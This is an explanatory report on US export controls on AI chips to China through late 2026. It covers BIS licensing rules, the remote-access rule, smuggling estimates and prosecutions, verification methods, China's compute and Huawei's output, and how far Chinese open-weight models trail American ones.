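The January 2026 rule put this into effect. BIS now reviews a chip's export to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 far exceeds the limits, so exports of it to China still face a presumption of denial.

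The exporter has to satisfy a long list of conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for the United States.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, who must not get remote access to them either.
- The buyer must check its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
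- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. It estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, which seems low for applications with nine certifications each.

Under the volume cap, exports of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of the computing power that American customers have received from the same chip since it first went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can receive at most 500,000, and BIS may approve fewer.

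This limit avoids the Diffusion Rule's forecasting problem because it depends on past sales, so nobody has to guess how much compute will be a lot in 2027. It also fits the aim of keeping the United States ahead, since China would hold at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases of any one chip. American companies can also buy faster chips that China cannot, and China's limit on H200s stops rising once American companies stop buying them.

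Half is still a generous share, though, and the cap applies to each product separately. A Chinese company that wanted more than its share of H200s could also apply for AMD's chips, which have their own allowance. The cap doesn't count the chips China makes for itself. It also doesn't limit how much compute exists in the world, because if American companies double their purchases, China's allowance doubles too.

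Oddly, the easier review applies only to chips that end up in China or Macau, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. BIS may have had a reason, such as keeping Southeast Asian capacity for American companies, but it does not give one in the rule.

If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the parameters of models trained on those chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s.

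The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia's chips had to go from Taiwan to America for testing before being shipped to China. They incurred a 25% tariff on entering the US, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collected its share as an import duty.

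### China's limits on its own companies

By late 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

It had begun to discourage such purchases the year before. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the Financial Times reported. That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that some half-built ones had to remove foreign chips already installed. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and Chinese chip makers such as Huawei need customers.

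In 2026 Chinese officials restricted imports of the H200. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

These are in effect purchase limits, although Beijing has mostly imposed them by instructing companies and withholding approvals, without publishing a number. They are easier to enforce than export controls because a government can punish its own companies directly, whereas BIS has to work through sellers and shippers in other countries. But they serve the Chinese chip industry and have little to do with AI safety, so Beijing will probably lift them whenever it needs the chips more than it needs to protect Huawei.

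### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The customer received no hardware or code, so nothing was exported. Chinese companies trained AI models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

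The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It keeps part of the old opinion but applies the licence requirement to the chips instead. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

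"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 330 B200s. A data centre just under the limit would take roughly a year to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so Chinese companies could still run ordinary cloud services and small experiments but would find it hard to train a leading model.

A company could try to avoid such a threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, so BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, but it would be difficult to do a single large training run across them. Running copies of a finished model would be much easier, since the copies don't need to communicate.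 The rule also does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.

According to the law firm, a single controlled American chip is enough to bring a foreign-made server under US re-export rules. Such servers are normally exempt if American parts make up only a small share of their value.

BIS exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption covers much of what companies like ByteDance do. It also makes a data centre's legal position depend on what its customers compute, which is much harder to check than how many chips they use.

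### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, as long as someone files monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, but the data-centre rule would still apply if the American company rented more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

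Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. BIS also made it harder for factories to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled when the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based in a country subject to licence requirements.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions." They must hold the licence by then, not just apply for it, so a slow review could make an honest operator miss the deadline. Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge, which is unsurprising because BIS had said for 17 years that renting was not an export.

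The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. Companies had spent 18 months unsure which parts of it still applied. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is what US agencies now call AI, under an executive order.) At the time, the Commerce Department was under criticism for its handling of chip exports, and Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive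 of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys all export laws.

The rule also appeared three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump has threatened technology restrictions before other such meetings. He may be willing to trade away parts of the rule. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. The interim rule is in force while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027, so the threshold and the exemptions could still change.

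### Nvidia stops selling

On November 17, the day after the government released the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and its forecast for the next quarter included none.

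Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in is a more likely cause than the November rule, which is mainly about data centres outside China. Nvidia had little reason to add to the H200s already in Hong Kong. The scandal over Huang had also made any sale to China politically awkward, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported growing scrutiny of the company's business there.

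Nvidia could easily afford to stop its licensed sales to China, which made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the same quarter.

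## How well have chip export controls been enforced?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought Nvidia chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. By comparison, the H20s that China imported legally before the United States restricted them in April 2025 were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s and cost almost $18 billion.

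### Estimating an illegal trade

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases they know about. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. The researchers gave each unknown quantity, such as the size of a typical order, a range based partly on press reports. They then used a computer to draw values from those ranges many times, which produced a range of possible totals. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been as low as 1% or as high as 40%.

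Selling these chips is legal inside China, which makes the trade easier to observe. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

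The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the second borrows from CNAS's model and both rely on some of the same journalism. Another estimate, of 452,000 H100-equivalents, isn't independent either, because it adds an analyst's figure for 2025 to CNAS's figure for 2024.

The result also depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Suppose that known cases really did bring 150,000 H100-equivalents into China:

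| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than those crimes.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are wrong, the total number of chips on the list will fall by more than a third.

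The estimates are good enough to show that smuggling became a serious problem. CNAS (2023) predicted thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and thought the tolerable number was tens or hundreds. But the estimates are too imprecise to show whether a particular crackdown worked. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but the ranges for the two years overlap. Stricter rules can also increase smuggling for a while. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in about three months after the US restricted the H20.

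### The prosecutions

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and they say the defendants used false records and deceived its compliance staff.

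Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them had reached one Chinese developer and worked as a single cluster, they could have pre-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about two days.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has reportedly been moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The manager, Steven Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

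Other cases are much smaller. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. In the American case against the company Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. They would have cost about $44 million at $25,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI's figures imply for other cases. Epoch AI also lists a case involving 400 older A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s.

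The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. They said fines for export violations had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. The fines figure covers all kinds of exports, and the departments published it while Commerce was under heavy criticism over Megaspeed.

These cases probably make people in the United States and Taiwan more careful, but prosecution is slow. Nearly a year passed between the $510 million of shipments and the indictment, and a conviction does not bring the chips back. The final buyers in China also have little reason to fear prosecution in the United States.

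### Chips that Chinese companies used legally

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, because renting them was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that even before then, Americans could need a licence to help train a model if they knew it would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China.

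Renting chips was lawful, so adding rented chips to the smuggling total overstates the failure of enforcement. Rented chips still count toward the compute Chinese developers could use, and an estimate that leaves them out will be too low. More inspectors could not have stopped these rentals without a change in the rules.

Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for data centres abroad. But from May 2025, many exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced this requirement.

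### A year of doubt about an old rule

The Diffusion Rule had made the 2023 requirement part of a worldwide one, so when the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters did not know whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

BIS answered more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the older duty still applied. BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they had obtained contrary to the guidance, but did not define the term, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out.

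On May 12, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had decided that the announcement about the Diffusion Rule was also a rule, so it could not take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in force. The GAO could not make BIS enforce it, but the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, even though BIS had told them to ignore it.

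Large exporters can hire lawyers to work out what the law requires, but a small reseller in Singapore may rely on the announcement alone. The confusion also gave dishonest sellers an excuse. Criminal export cases generally require proof that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and wilfulness is harder to prove when the government has left the law unclear.

BIS could have avoided much of this by publishing one page of guidance in May 2025, or by repealing the Diffusion Rule sooner than November 2026.

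### The disagreement over Megaspeed

In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspected of diverting chips. The Commerce Department took another 17 months to add the company to the Entity List.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive in the month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The Justice Department then took the lead with a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. As of November 11, 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026)).

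Much of the public suspicion of Megaspeed comes from the gap between the number of Nvidia GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 might have gone to China, or been in storage or somewhere Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI models the number diverted as anywhere from none to all of them. Megaspeed said on November 15 that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, AsiaOne reported.

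Two days before that statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the government's internal disagreement public. The Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed "for months", he said, "but Commerce has the pen" (quoted by the journalist Rupar, 2026). Trump said the dispute was between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and officials who wanted a "blowup", and called both views acceptable.

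The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). Applications for licences to supply Megaspeed or the six other companies added with it now face a presumption of denial.

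The timing of the listing seems to have been political. Commerce acted ten days after Bessent's criticism, while the criminal investigation was apparently still open. The department may have had a good reason to wait, since a public listing can disturb a criminal investigation, but the Entity List requires only evidence of a risk.

The delay mattered even though Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off, because Nvidia's decision did not bind server makers and resellers. An Entity List entry applies to them too.

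### A small agency

BIS has to enforce these rules and controls on many other goods around the world. Its 2025 budget was about $191 million, of which CNAS estimates about $55 million was for enforcement. Enforcement funding had fallen after adjusting for inflation, even though BIS took on much more work in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the chip controls began. CNAS estimates that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit.

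Nvidia's data-centre business took in as much as BIS's entire 2025 budget about every four hours in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say even the larger sum would not fully make up the shortage, and they also blame outdated technology. They therefore favour checks that exporters and private auditors can carry out without a large increase in government staff.

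More money would help with inspections and investigations, but it would not have settled the argument over Megaspeed. The May 2026 guidance could also have come out a year earlier at almost no cost.

### Inspections, returns, customer checks and audits

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check whether exporters and buyers are following the rules, and they think all ten could be working within about a year. A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, and nobody has tested them in an experiment.

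| Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Random return requests | High | No |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Yes |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | In similar forms |

In **on-site inspections**, inspectors compare the serial numbers of chips in a data centre with the numbers that should be there. BIS knows what exporters have shipped to a site over the years, but most owners don't have to report which chips are there now. Inspectors can also be shown decoys, which prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the group prepared for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm who is showing them around and to test whether the machines work.

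The "high" rating for inspections seems generous given how BIS has carried them out so far. Inspections are also expensive, so the paper suggests reserving them for risky exports. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, and are rated "medium".

International nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The same could happen with chips if inspectors visit only the data centres that owners have declared. They also need shipping records, company registers and tips from people inside the trade.

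**Random return requests** would work like a spot check on a library. BIS would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A missing chip would lead to an investigation. If a share *m* of an owner's chips has gone, and BIS asks for *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

The method works much better for large diversions than small ones. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had left, *m* would be about 37%, and five requests would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If an owner had diverted only 1%, reaching the same chance would take about 230 requests.

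A few more removals should not disrupt data centres much, because they already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 that Avellar and Grunewald cite. But BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Companies have a strong reason to answer the request if they still want American chips, but not if they have already sold everything and closed.

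In **stricter customer checks**, the exporter looks into who owns and runs the buyer, and whether its order makes sense for its business, before the sale. Software can search company records for links to firms on the Entity List, but it can't find links missing from those records. The checks also can't show where a chip goes after the sale. American law generally doesn't hold a chip maker responsible for a reseller's actions unless the chip maker knew about them or ignored clear warning signs.

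In **audits**, an independent firm would confirm that exporters had done these checks properly, which matters because salespeople lose money when they turn customers away. BIS has no system for accrediting these auditors. An audit of the paperwork could miss a case like the one at Super Micro, where a senior executive and others allegedly supplied false records, so auditors would have to compare the records with the actual chips.

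Several other proposals target the route from factory to data centre. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify chip distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies. CNAS suggests paying whistleblowers a share of the fines. The US financial regulator already does this, and an informer can receive 10–30% of the penalty. This may be the best value of all the proposals, because insiders have information that inspectors lack, and the reward comes out of the offender's fine.

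Avellar and Grunewald also give a high rating to chips that help verify their location, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require. They mainly argue for using several methods together. A buyer might get past any one of them, but each adds cost and another chance of being caught.

### How much leakage is too much?

Some smuggling is inevitable, and a control can still reduce a country's supply by much more than smugglers add back. The useful comparison is between the diverted chips and the number that the control kept out:

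share of the control undone = diverted chips ÷ (supply without controls − legal supply with controls)

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how many it would have had without controls. Suppose the answer is 5 million, so that the controls kept out 3.8 million:

| Diverted (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total supply | Share of the control undone |
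|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 8% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 17% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 42% |

On this assumption, the controls still had most of their intended effect even at the top of Epoch AI's range. But if China would have had only 2.5 million without controls, smuggling at the central estimate of 660,000 would undo about half of that effect. The same amount of smuggling could therefore weaken the controls slightly or seriously, depending on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

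The controls have some effect even on smuggled chips, which can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company with $1 billion to spend might get 20,000 to 27,000 H100s from smugglers, compared with 40,000 at the normal price.

The controls can keep the United States ahead in total compute despite considerable leakage, but stopping every Chinese developer from training a particular dangerous model would require much tighter enforcement. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and that many chips is only 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled. If enforcement had cut smuggling by 90%, enough chips would still have arrived for three such clusters.

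Chips bought in small orders would have to end up in the same place to train a large model. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would need about two and a half years to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A hundred scattered orders of that size are less worrying than one shipment of 30,000 chips to a single developer. Because BIS has so little money, it should concentrate on the largest purchases, which random checks are also most likely to catch.

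## What have export controls done to China's AI industry?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet on December 3, 2026, China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed American models. Supporters of export controls usually cite the difference in compute, and critics cite the small gap between the models. Neither figure shows the effect of the controls, because nobody knows what either figure would have been without them.

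### What would have happened without the controls?

No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison, so the best alternative is to project how much computing power China would have had without the controls. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other places the new rules covered had accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, uses a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If China had 20–25% of that total, it would have 4 to 5 million. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that it had about 1.8 million inside the country, so on this projection the controls reduced its total by 2 to 3 million.

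The projection assumes that China's share would have held steady while American companies rapidly increased their spending on AI. Chinese companies might not have kept up even without the controls. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But a company that is short of chips can't serve as many customers, so the controls may have caused some of that difference.

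Buyers also react to controls before they take effect. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out, so Huawei would probably be making AI chips today even without the controls.

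### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, added up every route by which Chinese companies get chips:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese chip makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
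| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk made a second estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and reached nearly the same total. It is still confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

Without the rented chips, China has about 9% of the world total by ChinaTalk's estimate, close to Epoch AI's 10%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's output from Epoch AI. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, all the AI chips in China have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone had in January 2026, which was 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

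According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), Chinese officials reported computing capacity of 788 billion billion operations per second at 16-bit precision by June 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If so, the smuggling total would be well above ChinaTalk's median.

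China legally bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed. Memory speed matters more for running models than for training them, so until April 2025 the controls restricted China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

The export controls were also slow to take effect. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 86% of the compute that China bought legally came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to stay under the American limits.

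### Huawei's output and its limits

Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should sell about 5.9 million in 2026. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's 2026 output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. ChinaTalk puts Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and the other Chinese makers at about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total, compared with 700,000 for Huawei.

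Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimated where the memory for its 2026 chips would come from:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips depend on Chinese-made HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM after that, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This forecast may be too low, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of the 2026 total. The 950PR has less than half the H100's memory speed, but Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, a stage of inference that depends less on fast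 memory.

Making enough processors seems to be easier. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

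This has already affected Huawei's products. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which counts as about 0.77 of an H100. Its replacement, the 950, relies much more on SMIC. Huawei made the 950's processors smaller, probably because too many large ones would have been defective. The 950 counts as only about 0.5 of an H100, so by this measure Huawei's newest AI chip is about a third slower than the 910C. Some of the compute that ChinaTalk lists as Chinese also depends on Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory.

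The memory shortage may not last. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times as large. But 15 million is about as many as the whole world had in January 2026.

### Which chips trained the leading Chinese models?

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, the base of the reasoning model R1 that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies bought while sales were still allowed.

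DeepSeek next tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames the immaturity of CANN, the software developers use to program Ascend chips. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, for years, and their demanding work exposes faults that Nvidia then fixes.

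A lack of Ascend chips in one place is probably no longer the obstacle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, though it is unclear whether developers could get near 40% with Huawei's software.

Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to power training runs, according to Hugging Face. Much less is publicly known about the chips used for the newest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight leader. If Moonshot AI, its developer, trained it on Nvidia chips in another country, the model's success is evidence of what the old gap in the rules on renting allowed. If Moonshot used Ascend chips, Huawei has solved a problem its engineers could not solve with R2. These possibilities have opposite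 implications for future controls.

### How far behind are the models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on December 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model by December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

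Those 93 days include the time since Kimi's release. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot had already unveiled the model on October 23. That was only 52 days after Fable 5.1. The model had also overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related index. The shorter figures are more useful for judging what Chinese developers can do, though November 4 is the right date for judging what anyone can download.

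Other estimates from 2026 use different tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, made one after Kimi K3's release in July, and Epoch AI has its own index of general ability. For cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute published an estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI published one by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

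| Date (2026) | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July | Interconnects | General | 3–5 months |
| July | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

The gaps are probably larger in ordinary use, because developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, such as the ones that found weaknesses in internet cryptography.

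The testers behind the two cybersecurity estimates used different tasks and models, so the estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI's own measurements show the gap shrinking from 6–10 months during most of 2025. A developer can also widen the gap on purpose. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

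### What fewer chips cost Chinese companies

One reading is that the controls worked, but mainly by limiting the scale at which Chinese AI companies can operate. A company can train a good model with a small share of the country's chips, as DeepSeek did. It needs far more chips to run the model for hundreds of millions of people, and more still to test ideas for the next one, since most experiments fail.

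Chinese developers have said that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a lot of computing power to research, while serving customers used up most of his team's. Both had a reason to exaggerate, since they had an interest in cheaper and easier access to American chips, but they were also admitting that their own companies were at a disadvantage.

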